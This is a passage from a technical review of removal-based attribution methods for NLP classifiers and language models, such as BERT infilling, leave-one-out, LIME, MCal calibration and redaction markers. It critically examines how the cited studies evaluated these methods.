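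This error can't occur when input marginalization removes a single token, because if the classifier ignores that token, every infill gives the same prediction and the score is zero. But the only input the function uses can also score zero, as the top row shows. Suppose that a news classifier recognises articles about Hong Kong by the word "Hong" alone. When "Hong" is masked, BERT restores it from "Kong" almost every time, so "Hong" scores close to zero and the explanation misses the evidence the classifier used. "Kong" scores zero too, because the classifier ignores it.

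Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice depends on the purpose. They recommend interventional removal for explaining a refused loan, because the applicant wants to know what the bank's model responded to. In their test on real loan data, changing the features that this method ranked highest lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than changing those the alternative ranked highest. This result is almost true by definition for a linear model, because they changed each feature by setting it to its average, and the interventional score is exactly the effect of doing so.

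A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares less about any particular model. For this case, Chen and colleagues simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and conditional removal found more of the 40. It spread credit over correlated genes, including some the model had left out.

They think most explanations should be true to the model, which would favour interventional removal for auditing a text classifier. But they also mention the standard objection that interventional removal tests models on impossible data points, which in text is the OOD problem. A replacement has to fit its context for the sentence to look normal, but it has to be independent of that context to isolate the token's effect. These requirements conflict most where the context largely determines the word.

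Kim and colleagues weighted infills by their frequency in the training data, which is close to interventional removal. They found the resulting explanations misleading, but they judged this by whether the highlighted words looked sensible, which is not evidence about what the classifier used.

Jumelet and Zuidema compared the approaches on an artificial language of nested round and square brackets. They trained small models to tell valid strings from corrupted ones with 100% accuracy, which requires identifying the brackets that belong together. They then removed brackets in pairs and checked whether removing matching pairs had the largest effect. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is chance.

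| Replacement for the removed pair | Average result |
|---|---|
| Zero vectors | 0.684 |
| Interventional, each bracket drawn separately | 0.822 |
| Interventional, both brackets drawn together | 0.938 |
| Conditional | 0.956 |
| The same brackets in the other shape | 1.000 |

Conditional removal did slightly better than the best interventional version, but under ideal conditions. The language was small enough to sample from directly, so there was no need to approximate it with a language model.

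The results were very different for a RoBERTa model that judges whether English sentences are grammatical. Jumelet and Zuidema checked whether words interacted most strongly with the words they depend on grammatically. Padding tokens scored 0.757 and zero vectors 0.702, while the two interventional versions were close to chance at 0.518 and 0.491. Jumelet and Zuidema left conditional removal with a masked language model to future work. The ranking from the bracket language therefore doesn't establish which method to use on real text.

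Masked fine-tuning has the same conflict. It trains the classifier to predict the label from the visible features, and *Explaining by Removing* treats this as an approximation to conditional removal. The classifier can therefore learn to treat "Kong" as evidence that the masked word is "Hong".

### Infills for models that generate text

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, adapt infilling to decoder-only models, where the prediction to explain is the next token. One of their prompts describes a flight to Japan and ends "I was staying in the capital". To find out which words lead the model to its next word, they repeat three steps:

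1. Pick 30% of the tokens at random and replace them with RoBERTa's predictions.
2. Measure how far the probability of the original next token falls.
3. Raise the scores of the replaced tokens and lower those of the others if the probability fell, and do the opposite if it rose.

The method stops when replacing the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores still leaves the original next token among the model's top three predictions. Each round tests many tokens together, so the method doesn't need hundreds of runs for every position. It also needs no gradients or fine-tuning. But the final scores are all positive and add up to 1, so they can't show that a token made the prediction less likely.

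Zhao and Shan report that their method was consistently more faithful than seven others on three tasks and six models of about 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. But they measured faithfulness by setting random parts of the token embeddings to zero. The models never trained on such embeddings, so the evaluation has the same problem that the infills are meant to solve.

When a model generates text, the words it has already written are both inputs to the next prediction and part of its answer, so it is unclear whether they should be replaced. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that a score has no fixed meaning until one decides what it should explain. Replacing the model's own earlier words makes sense for explaining one next-token prediction, but may hide the role of the prompt if the aim is to explain the whole answer.

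Some providers return only text, without probabilities. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) describes a method for this case. It asks another language model for synonyms of a word, collects 40 responses to the original prompt and 40 to each altered one, and converts them all into embeddings. The score is the energy distance between the two sets:

2 × (average distance between the sets) − (average distance within the first) − (average distance within the second)

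Subtracting the distances within each set accounts for variation in a model's responses to the same prompt. With five synonyms for each of 20 words, the method would need 4,040 responses.

Synonyms among the replacements also change what the score measures. Replacing "superb" with "excellent" keeps the meaning, so a model that handles both words correctly should give nearly the same output, and "superb" will get a low score even if its meaning mattered a lot. A high score shows that the output is sensitive to the choice of wording.

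## Infilling tested against plain deletion

Kim and colleagues compared input marginalization with replacing words by a padding token or an unknown token, but not with deleting them. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) added this comparison and found no evidence that input marginalization works better than leave-one-out with deletion. The revised study appeared at a conference in November 2022.

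The classifiers were BERT models fine-tuned on SST-2, e-SNLI and MultiRC. e-SNLI adds annotators' markings of the words important for each label to SNLI. In MultiRC, the classifier reads a paragraph and a question and decides whether a proposed answer is correct. Examples average about 20 tokens in SST-2, 24 in e-SNLI and 299 in MultiRC, and the classifiers' accuracy was 92.7%, 90.9% and 69.1%, respectively.

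To save computation, Pham and colleagues averaged over BERT's ten most likely infills instead of the hundreds that Kim and colleagues used. This hardly changed the method's overall results on SST-2, but the scores from the two versions had an average correlation of only 0.72. An explanation of a single sentence could therefore look rather different with the full method.

### A test that uses the method's own removal operator

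Kim and colleagues' test replaces the highest-scoring tokens, up to 20% of the text, with BERT's infills and measures the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. Input marginalization also uses BERT's infills, so Pham and colleagues suspected a bias and repeated the test, deleting the tokens instead.

| Dataset | How the test removes tokens | Input marginalization | Leave-one-out, deletion | Leave-one-out, padding token | Leave-one-out, unknown token |
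|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT infills | 0.4922 | 0.5065 | 0.4970 | 0.5047 |
| SST-2 | Deletion | 0.4732 | 0.4241 | 0.4374 | 0.4464 |
| e-SNLI | BERT infills | 0.2816 | 0.3328 | 0.3240 | 0.3636 |
| e-SNLI | Deletion | 0.3912 | 0.2506 | 0.2798 | 0.3742 |

Input marginalization is the best of the four methods when the test uses infills and the worst when it uses deletion. The pattern was the same on SST-2 when the infills came from RoBERTa instead of BERT.

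Leave-one-out has an advantage when the test deletes words, because it gives its highest score to the word whose deletion lowers confidence most, and the test deletes that word first. No other method can do better on this step, and a 20-token sentence has only four steps. When the test uses infills, leave-one-out may waste a step on a predictable word, because BERT can put the same word back. Input marginalization gives such words low scores, so it seldom picks them.

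Neither version of the test can show which method is more faithful. Kim and colleagues chose infills because deleting tokens makes the input unfamiliar to the model again, and the deletion results don't resolve that concern. But their evidence for input marginalization looks much weaker because the ranking of the methods depends on which test is used.

Pham and colleagues argue that comprehensiveness and sufficiency have the same bias in principle, since these measures also remove tokens. In practice, if an attribution method beats others on a test that uses its own removal operator, the result should not count in its favor. A win is stronger evidence when the test uses a competing method's operator, or one that none of the methods use.

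Changing the operator doesn't always change the ranking of explanation methods. *SyntaxShap* (2024) tested explanations of two text-generating models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, by removing the tokens that each method rated unimportant. The conclusions about which methods were better were the same whether those tokens were hidden from attention or replaced with random ones. Running a test with two operators is still the simplest way to find out whether the choice matters.

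### Retraining the classifier

Pham and colleagues also used ROAR on SST-2, both by deleting the highest-scoring tokens, as ROAR usually does, and by replacing them with BERT's infills. The table gives the average accuracy of five retrained classifiers. Lower accuracy means the attribution method was better at finding important words.

| Tokens removed | Leave-one-out, deletion | Input marginalization | Random tokens | p-value, leave-one-out against input marginalization |
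|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, deleted | 74.59 | 76.22 | 89.22 | 0.037 |
| 20%, deleted | 68.94 | 70.07 | 87.75 | 0.174 |
| 30%, deleted | 67.89 | 66.54 | 85.62 | 0.197 |
| 10%, infilled | 76.79 | 77.36 | 89.38 | 0.267 |
| 20%, infilled | 71.95 | 71.56 | 88.23 | 0.631 |
| 30%, infilled | 67.62 | 67.68 | 85.21 | 0.925 |

Infilling and leave-one-out are both far better than choosing tokens at random, and they are hard to tell apart. Leave-one-out has a statistically significant lead in only one row. If there were no real difference, six independent comparisons would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 26% of the time. That row also comes from the version of the test that deletes words, which may favor leave-one-out because it deletes words too. The results are best read as a draw, which counts against infilling because it needs many times as much computation.

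### Agreement with human highlights

The next test compared the highest-scoring tokens with the words annotators had marked as important. Pham and colleagues set all negative scores to zero because annotators mark only words that support a label. They then chose the cut-off that gave each method its best result.

The number of tokens a method highlights strongly affects this comparison. On MultiRC, leave-one-out highlighted 27% of the tokens and input marginalization only 6%, while people marked 16%. These shares can be used to estimate the F1 score that each method would get by highlighting the same number of tokens at random.

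| Dataset | Leave-one-out, deletion | Random, same number of tokens | Input marginalization | Random, same number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| e-SNLI, marked by at least two annotators | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| e-SNLI, marked by three annotators | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| MultiRC | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Leave-one-out has the higher F1 score in every row. Its lead looks largest on MultiRC, where the gap mostly reflects how many tokens each method marks, since neither does much better than random highlighting. MultiRC's annotators marked whole sentences, which also favours a method that highlights more text. On SST, input marginalization was more precise (0.51 compared with 0.48) but found fewer of the words that annotators had marked. The clearest evidence for leave-one-out is on e-SNLI, especially for words that all three annotators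 marked.

An explanation that agrees with human highlights isn't necessarily faithful to the classifier. Pham and colleagues reason that a classifier that predicts human labels well should rely on the words people consider important. This doesn't follow for SNLI, where a classifier can use cues in the hypothesis instead. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh argue that datasets for testing faithfulness should not have human highlights, to keep human intuition out of the evaluation.

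### Randomising the classifier's last layer

An explanation of a classifier should change when the classifier does. Pham and colleagues replaced the final layer's weights with random ones and recomputed the scores. On SST-2, 71.41% of the leave-one-out scores changed sign, compared with 62.27% of the input marginalization scores. On e-SNLI, the figures were 56.07% and 49.57%.

These percentages are hard to interpret, at least for a two-class model. Swapping the final layer's weights for the two classes reverses the sign of every score, and the swapped weights are equally likely to be drawn at random. If the explained class stays the same, about half the signs should therefore change on average with either method. Pham and colleagues used three classifiers per dataset, so the SST-2 figures may depend a good deal on which random weights they drew.

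The change in the size of the scores is better evidence. On SST-2, it averaged 0.46 for leave-one-out and 0.31 for input marginalization. On e-SNLI, the averages were 0.26 and 0.16. Input marginalization's scores were smaller to begin with on SST-2, which may account for some of the difference, but on e-SNLI the two methods' scores started at the same average size.

### One missing word does little damage

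Pham and colleagues give two reasons why infills didn't improve on deletion. One is that deleting a single word causes little trouble. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the classifiers lost on different kinds of reduced input.

| Reduced input | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token deleted | 3.52 | 4.92 | 1.10 |
| One token replaced by BERT | 2.20 | 4.86 | 0.24 |
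| About half the tokens deleted, as in LIME | 16.38 | 25.74 | 17.85 |

Infilling can recover at most about one point of accuracy when only one word is missing. Some of that gain may come from BERT often putting the original word back.

Accuracy doesn't measure drops in confidence that leave the predicted class unchanged. The figures therefore show that single deletions rarely change a prediction, but not that leave-one-out scores are undistorted. The losses for LIME are partly due to missing information.

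Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's results provide some independent support. Their test replaces each method's highest-scoring tokens with infills until the prediction changes or 50% of the tokens have been replaced. For the fine-tuned Gemma model on SST-2, the test had to replace 33.4% to 36.6% of tokens when leave-one-out with zero vectors chose them, depending on the infilling model, and 44.3% to 46.0% when they were chosen at random. Leave-one-out did well even though it doesn't use infills itself. KernelSHAP, which removes many tokens at once, did no better than random (44.1% to 45.9%). This could be because removing so many tokens heavily damages the text, but KernelSHAP may also have needed more samples.

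### Predictable words score near zero

The other reason is that, as with "Hong Kong", input marginalization gives low scores to words that the context implies. In a sentence about people preparing "hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a likelihood of 0.9997, "air" 0.988 and "balloons" 0.963 when each is the only word missing. All three therefore score close to zero, and they still did after Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's last layer three times.

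Suppose that the original word has a likelihood of 0.98 and the classifier's confidence with it is 0.98. The only alternative has a likelihood of 0.02 and lowers confidence to 0.10. The average is then

0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.962

and the score in log-odds is 5.6 − 4.7, or about 0.9. If deleting the word also lowers confidence to 0.10, leave-one-out gives it a score of about 8.8.

BERT often predicted the original word. Its top prediction was correct for 49% of tokens in SST, 59% in e-SNLI and 65% in MultiRC. For words that people had marked as important, the figures were 41%, 43% and 69%. When the top prediction was correct, its average likelihood was between 0.81 and 0.86.

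Pham and colleagues conclude that a likelihood of 0.81 limits a word's score to 0.19. That limit holds for a difference in probability, but their scores are in log-odds, where a predictable word can score much higher if the classifier is very confident. The next table extends the example to other likelihoods and to a classifier with 0.999 confidence. The alternative still lowers confidence to 0.10.

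| Likelihood of the original word | Score at confidence 0.98 | Score at confidence 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as deletion in this example) | 8.8 | 13.1 |
| 0.50 | 5.4 | 9.7 |
| 0.80 | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| 0.98 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Predictable words therefore do not always score near zero, although extreme cases such as "hot" do. The more general problem is that scores shrink by different amounts for different words, which can change their order. A word with a likelihood of 0.98 can rank below one that matters far less to the classifier but is harder to guess.

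Pham and colleagues object to leaving the original word out of the average. When a word is highly predictable, the other infills have almost no likelihood, so inserting them would bring back unfamiliar text. This is a fair concern for "hot air balloons", where few other words make sense. They suggest instead that infilling may be more useful for whole phrases, which are harder to guess from the remaining text.

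A language model's tendency to produce normal text also distorts infilling scores on CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021), a thesis that extends his work with Alt, Harbecke compared sentences that a RoBERTa model had classified correctly with high confidence. Word scores averaged 0.275 in ungrammatical sentences and 0.038 in grammatical ones. BERT can repair "The person confessed responsible" by changing "confessed" to "was", but it seldom makes a grammatical sentence ungrammatical. Deletion instead gives higher scores to words in grammatical sentences.

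### Can a low score for a redundant word be right?

Harbecke's thesis contains a reply to the objection about predictable words. In the review "good film , but very glum .", BERT restored the comma in 84 of 100 samples and the full stop in all 100. He takes this to mean that the information in these tokens was "not completely lost", because the context still implied them. If the score measures how much information a word adds to the rest of the sentence, a word that the context fully determines should score zero.

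On this view, "hot" still scores near zero after the classifier's last layer changes because a redundant word adds no information for any classifier. *Explaining by Removing* supports this view with a proof that scores can be interpreted using information theory when features are removed according to their conditional distribution given the features that remain.

But conditional replacement "changes the question being answered" (*How do features act in an individual prediction?*, 2026). The low score still misleads anyone who needs an explanation that is true to the model, in Chen and colleagues' terms.

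A low infilling score is also ambiguous, since the classifier may ignore the word or the context may make it redundant. Removing "hot air balloons" as a unit would help distinguish the two cases. If the phrase scores high while each word scores near zero, the words are redundant with one another rather than irrelevant. Harbecke mentions a similar limitation, that replacing one word at a time can't measure the joint effect of "good", "but" and "glum" on the classification.

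### Infills help LIME

LIME deletes half the words on average, so realistic text should matter more for it. Pham and colleagues changed LIME to fill every gap with BERT's most likely word, kept LIME's default settings and used 1,000 samples per sentence. They then compared the original and changed versions on SST-2 with ROAR, where lower accuracy is again better.

| Tokens removed | LIME with deletion | LIME with infills |
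|---|---|---|
| 10%, deleted | 75.51 | 73.99 |
| 20%, deleted | 75.30 | 72.22 |
| 30%, deleted | 77.45 | 70.82 |
| 10%, infilled | 78.14 | 74.13 |
| 20%, infilled | 73.44 | 70.44 |
| 30%, infilled | 70.57 | 70.48 |

LIME with infills did better in every row, and also in three further comparisons where a BERT model adapted to film reviews filled the gaps. The first three rows are the most convincing, because infilling did better there even though the test deletes words, as ordinary LIME does. The 6.6-point gap in the third row is less reliable than it looks. Ordinary LIME's result got worse when the test removed more words, which suggests that something other than explanation quality affected the retrained classifiers.

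Infilling didn't bring the same improvement when LIME's selections were compared with human highlights. LIME's F1 score on SST was 0.568 with deletion and 0.557 with infills, and adapting BERT to film reviews made no difference. The two results could both be right, since the tests measure different things. If so, the infills helped LIME find words that classifiers can learn from but that people wouldn't necessarily mark.

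Pham and colleagues use one infill per gap, a shortcut they justify by BERT's average likelihood of at least 0.81 for its first choice. But that figure comes only from texts with a single missing word that BERT predicted correctly. When half the words are missing, BERT's first choice probably has a much lower likelihood, and averaging over several infills might improve the results further.

Even with infills, LIME isn't the best choice for short texts. Plain leave-one-out lowered accuracy more than LIME with infills in three of the six rows, including those where the test deleted 20% and 30% of the tokens. Leave-one-out also needs only about 20 runs of the classifier per sentence, compared with LIME's 1,000, and no language model.

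### Later comparisons

No one seems to have repeated the whole set of tests, but several later papers are relevant to parts of it. *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (2023) discusses Anchors, a method that looks for a small set of words sufficient to keep the prediction the same. Filling the gaps with BERT made Anchors ten times slower than using a fixed mask token, even on short documents, and gave "no significant advantage in explanations".

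In text generation, Zhao and Shan compared RoBERTa's infills with random words, either unrestricted or of the same part of speech. The random words didn't consistently make the explanations more faithful. The infills' main advantage here was speed, because the search settled much earlier with them, while with random words it often needed thousands of steps.

Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result for infilling in *LIME-LLM*, using a large language model instead of BERT. For each explanation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 versions of the text, keeping some words fixed and replacing the rest. It tried to preserve the predicted label in half of them and change it in the other half. The researchers tested BERT classifiers on 50 examples each from SST-2, CoLA and HateXplain, a collection of hateful and offensive posts. They measured how well each method ranked the words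 that people had marked, where 1 is a perfect score and 0.5 is chance.

| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME with deletion | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| Whole-sentence paraphrases | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM has the highest score on all three datasets, but LIME's score of 0.255 on CoLA is far below chance, which means that it usually ranked the marked words below the others. Reversing LIME's ranking would score 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, higher than LIME-LLM on both. The cause may be how the comparison handled the signs of LIME's scores. SHAP, which also deletes tokens, is a more credible baseline, and LIME-LLM beats it by only 0.054 on CoLA.

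The choice of examples may also favour infilling. Mihaila and colleagues used only ungrammatical sentences from CoLA, the class in which Harbecke found that infills produce high scores. They also left out the examples the classifier got wrong, where the words it used are most likely to differ from those a person would choose. The poor results for whole-sentence paraphrases, which a language model also wrote, show that fluent text alone isn't enough. Changing many words at once makes it hard to tell which one affected the prediction.

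The larger concern is that Claude's judgement may influence the explanation. The method tends to replace words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and the prompt forbids synonyms for them when the aim is to change the label. Agreement with human annotators could therefore come from the language model rather than the classifier. Mihaila and colleagues report no test of faithfulness such as ROAR. Randomising the classifier's last layer, as Pham and colleagues did, would be a useful check, because any remaining agreement could not come from what the classifier had learned about the labels.

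## When the model cannot be retrained

Someone who uses a model through a provider's interface usually can't change its weights, so they can't use masked fine-tuning. Averaging over infills doesn't require changing the weights, but it takes many more runs of the model. Sridhar and colleagues propose a method called MCal that needs less computation. It also leaves the weights unchanged, and it corrects the model's outputs.

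### How MCal works

A classifier first gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. With two classes, the gap between the logits is the log-odds, so a gap of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88. MCal takes the logits z for a reduced input and applies an affine map, which means multiplying them by a matrix and adding a constant to each result:

corrected logits = Wz + b

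With four classes, W has 16 entries and b has four, so there are only 20 numbers to fit:

1. Run the model on complete texts and record the class it predicts for each.
2. Remove random words from the same texts, run the model again and record the logits.
3. Choose W and b so that the corrected probabilities for the reduced texts favour the classes from step 1 as strongly as possible.

The procedure needs no labelled data, because the target is the model's own prediction, right or wrong. With u for the corrected logits and y for the class from step 1, the loss on one example is

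ln( Σ exp(u_c) ) − u_y, summed over the classes c

The first term is convex in u and the second is linear. Since z is fixed, u depends linearly on W and b, so the loss is convex in W and b, and training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global. In tests with different amounts of training data, no fit took longer than five seconds.

Sridhar and colleagues also say that training always reaches the same solution. This claim is slightly too strong, because adding the same number to every entry of b doesn't change the probabilities, so many solutions are equivalent. Also, if some choice of W and b classifies every training example correctly, the loss keeps falling as the entries grow and never reaches a minimum. A small penalty on large entries solves both problems.

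The skew tends to grow with the share of words removed, so they recommend fitting a separate calibrator for each removal rate and using the one with the nearest rate. For text, they used ten rates from 0 to 90%. This spacing is too coarse for leave-one-out on long texts. Removing one word from a 100-word question gives a rate of 1%, so the nearest calibrator is the one for 0%, which was fitted only on complete questions and can't correct for missing words. It makes more sense to fit a calibrator for leave-one-out on texts that are missing exactly one word.

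### Results on medical questions

The language experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MedQA and MedMCQA, two sets of multiple-choice medical questions. Sridhar and colleagues replaced random words with the string "UNKWORDS" and measured the missingness bias in the model's answers. The table gives the bias averaged over the removal rates, so lower values are better.

| Remedy | MedQA | MedMCQA |
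|---|---|---|
| None | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| Deletion instead of "UNKWORDS" | 0.150 | 0.259 |
| Attention masking | 0.0268 | 0.140 |
| Retraining on reduced inputs | 0.170 | 0.152 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.157 | 0.781 |
| Platt scaling | 0.0948 | 0.113 |
| MCal | 0.000944 | 0.00901 |

A model would have a missingness bias of 0.17 if it spread its answers evenly over four options on complete questions, but on reduced ones picked one option 52% of the time and divided the rest equally among the other three. MCal reduced missingness bias by a factor of about 170 on MedQA and 21 on MedMCQA, and it had the lowest bias on five of the six image and tabular datasets.

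MCal has a built-in advantage on this measure because fitting it comes close to optimising the measure directly. At the minimum of its loss, the average corrected probability of each class equals that class's share of the predictions on complete texts, because the derivative of the loss with respect to each entry of b is the difference between the two. Fitting one calibrator per rate makes this true at every rate, at least on the training data. The table counts predicted classes instead of averaging probabilities, so a low value isn't guaranteed.

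Some of the comparisons are weak. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same positive number, which can't change the predicted class, so the bias should be the same as with no remedy. The 0.781 on MedMCQA looks like a misprint or a failed fit. MCal also had ten calibrators, while retraining produced a single model for all removal rates. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that MCal typically does worse than retraining when it has only one calibrator. The retrained Llama was also slightly more biased than the original on MedQA, so it may not be a good example of what retraining can do.

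Attention masking is worth trying first for someone who has the model's weights but can't retrain it. It needed no fitting and removed five sixths of the bias on MedQA, but only a quarter on MedMCQA.

### Is the bias superficial?

Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a "superficial artifact" of the model's outputs, because such a simple correction removes it. The bias is usually assumed to come from how the model represents damaged inputs. The researchers acknowledge that some kinds of model may be harder to correct.

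The correction can be wrong. For example, a sentiment classifier might give a review a 0.88 probability of being positive, and the calibrator might have learned to add 1.5 to the log-odds whenever a word is missing.

| Word removed | Confidence left | Score | Confidence left, corrected | Score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant word | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| The word that expressed the opinion | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.06 |

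The correction is right for the irrelevant word. Whether it is right for the other word depends on why the confidence fell to 0.50. If the gap skewed this input as much as the first one, the remaining words still supported "positive" and 0.82 is correct. If the classifier gave 0.50 because it had no evidence left, the correction hides the importance of the word that mattered most. MCal cannot distinguish these cases because it receives only the logits and treats any two inputs with the same logits alike.

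The fit finds the best correction on average over random removals. Most words in a review have little to do with its sentiment, so most training texts with one word missing have lost nothing important, and the best correction for them is to restore the original prediction. But explanations are mainly useful for finding the words that do matter to the sentiment.

The two words in the table keep their order. With two classes, this kind of correction adds a constant to the log-odds, which changes the size of the scores but not the order of the words in a text. With more classes, the order can change too.

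One could separate the two cases by using texts in which the decisive evidence is known. For a frozen language model, one could write a prompt that includes an invented fact among unrelated sentences, such as which of four boxes holds a parcel, and ends with a question about which box it is. One would then delete the word that identifies the box from one copy of the prompt and an irrelevant word from another. A good correction should give each box a probability of about 0.25 in the first copy and restore the original confidence in the second. Sridhar and colleagues did not run such an experiment.

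They tested LIME and SHAP explanations only on brain scans, with a single calibrator for all removal rates. After calibration, sufficiency was lower, which they take as a sign of better explanations. Comprehensiveness, which they call sensitivity, was also lower, which they take as a sign of a more robust model. But both measures fall whenever a correction raises confidence on reduced inputs, including those that have lost their evidence. Calculating the same measures for randomly chosen regions would show how much of the improvement was unrelated to the explanations.

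Sridhar and colleagues also applied MCal to GPT-4o-mini, a model available only through an interface, on selected MedQA questions. For one question about a drug's side effects, LIME after calibration gave more weight to "hematuria" (blood in the urine) and "pain", and less to "suprapubic", which describes a part of the body. The change looks medically sensible, but they say that experts would need to check it and that its faithfulness needs further testing.

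### Telling the model that words are missing

A marker such as "UNKWORDS" has no obvious meaning to a language model, but a prompt can explain a marker to an instruction-tuned model. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) do this in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* Their sentiment prompt states that the paragraph may contain redacted words marked "[REDACTED]" and allows four answers: positive, negative, neutral and unknown. They used a marker instead of deleting words to keep the text grammatical.

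They used the prompt to check models' explanations of their own answers:

1. Ask the model for the words without which it could not determine the sentiment.
2. Replace those words with the marker.
3. Start a new session, so that the earlier conversation can't influence the model, and ask for the sentiment again.

The explanation passes if the model can no longer classify the paragraph. This check needs only text output. Many language models tend to decline to answer when important information is missing, which makes confidence-based scores impractical, but this check makes use of that tendency.

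Results varied by model and task across versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, lists of important words worked on an entailment task and an artificial question-answering task, but not on film reviews or reading comprehension. Madsen and colleagues conclude that such explanations should not be trusted in general.

Madsen and colleagues also tested whether the warning about redaction does any harm. The 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy was nearly the same whether the prompt mentioned "[REDACTED]", mentioned "[REMOVED]" or contained no warning. This test used complete paragraphs, so it shows that the warning is harmless when nothing is missing, but not that the model treats the marker as a neutral gap. They accept that nobody can prove a model understands what the user means by the marker.

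Redacting a few random words would be a simple control. If that produces "unknown" almost as often as redacting the words the model listed, the model is probably responding to the markers themselves. Halbe's visual model had a similar fault, answering "unanswerable" to complete questions with unfamiliar wording.

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) ran leave-one-out with the same marker on two versions of Tulu 2, an instruction-tuned model based on Llama 2. They replaced the highest-scoring word in each text with "[REDACTED]" and checked whether the predicted class changed. They did the same with the single word rated most important in the model's own explanation. They also tried replacing the highest-scoring word with one the model had selected to favour its second most likely class. The table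 gives the share of predictions that changed across 1,000 tweets labelled by sentiment.

| Change to the text | Tulu 2, 7B | Tulu 2, 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Redact the word the model named | 12.4% | 13.4% |
| Redact the highest-scoring word | 34.2% | 30.4% |
| Replace the highest-scoring word with an opposing one | 33.1% | 43.5% |

Asking the model is therefore a poor substitute for erasure, although leave-one-out had an advantage because it chose words using the same marker as the test. In a larger sample, with no limit on the number of words the models could name, redacting the named words changed only 21.6% of the smaller model's predictions and 23.4% of the larger model's.

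The last two rows give reason to doubt that the marker is neutral. A neutral marker should change fewer predictions than a word that favours the other class. It did with the larger model, but with the smaller one it changed slightly more. Either the marker has an effect of its own, or the smaller model was bad at choosing opposing words. Redacting random words would help distinguish these explanations too.

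Doi and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the leave-one-out results, which made the models' own explanations more faithful in most cases. A frozen model cannot be fine-tuned this way.

### Removing sentences and other whole units

A marker is largely unnecessary when the removed part is a complete unit. Rychener and colleagues found that a missing sentence was harder to detect than five missing words. Prompts for large language models often contain other units that can be removed cleanly, such as a retrieved document or a worked example.

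In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) run a model with and without a hint in the prompt and record whether its answer changes. In their illustration, the hint is the line "Hint: B", added to a multiple-choice question. Without that line, the prompt is still an ordinary question, so a changed answer is easier to interpret than it would be after removing a word from the middle of a sentence.

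A second model, the explainer, then learns to predict whether removing tokens would change the answer and what the new answer would be. The model under study stays frozen. In principle, a customer could train an explainer on answers collected through an interface and save on later runs. But the explainer learns from the results of removals, so if the model behaves oddly on reduced prompts, the explainer learns to predict that odd behaviour.

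Removing larger units gives a coarser explanation. A sentence in a medical question may report both a symptom and the patient's age, and removing it doesn't show which of the two mattered. One could remove sentences first and then redact single words only in the sentences whose removal changed the answer.

### What each level of access allows

| Access | Possible tests |
|---|---|
| Text output only | Changed answers, repeated sampling, an "unknown" option, missingness bias |
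| Probabilities of the answer options | Leave-one-out scores, LIME, MCal |
| Probabilities of any text the user supplies | Effect of a removal on a whole stored response |
| Weights, without retraining | Attention masking, embedding tests, MaSF |

*DeltaTrace* (2026) needs at least the third level. It keeps the model's original response fixed and measures how much less likely that response becomes when parts of the prompt are missing:

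F = Σ ln p(token t of the response | prompt, earlier response tokens)

Suppose a response has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. If removing a sentence from the prompt lowers the second probability to 0.4 and leaves the others the same, F falls by ln(0.8/0.4), or about 0.69. An interface that reports probabilities only for newly generated text can't supply these numbers, because the model may generate a different response after the removal.

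Keeping the response fixed makes long answers comparable, but it can hide how much the response depends on the prompt. If the response begins by restating a fact from the prompt, the model can use that restatement when it scores the later tokens. Removing the fact from the prompt may then affect little more than the score of the restatement.

*DeltaTrace* replaces the removed tokens in its reference prompt with the end-of-text token. Unlike a new mask token, this token has a meaning that the model learned in training, but it signals that the text has ended rather than that something is missing. A row of these tokens in the middle of a prompt is probably unfamiliar to the model.

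*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* computes its scores from the model's next-token probabilities, so it doesn't work with text output alone. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) tries to avoid most of the removals by learning to predict their effects from attention weights, which users of a rented model normally can't see.

### Working from text alone

When a model returns only text, the simplest test is to remove a word and check whether the answer changes. Often it does not. In Doi and colleagues' experiment, removing even the highest-scoring word left the prediction unchanged in about two thirds of the tweets.

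If the interface lets the model's answers vary, sending each prompt many times gives a finer measure, because the share of responses giving an answer estimates that answer's probability. If the true probability falls from 0.88 to 0.62, 100 responses to each of the two prompts are enough to detect the fall clearly, since the expected difference is 0.26 with a standard error of 0.06. If it falls from 0.88 to 0.83, each prompt needs about 400 responses before the difference is twice its standard error.

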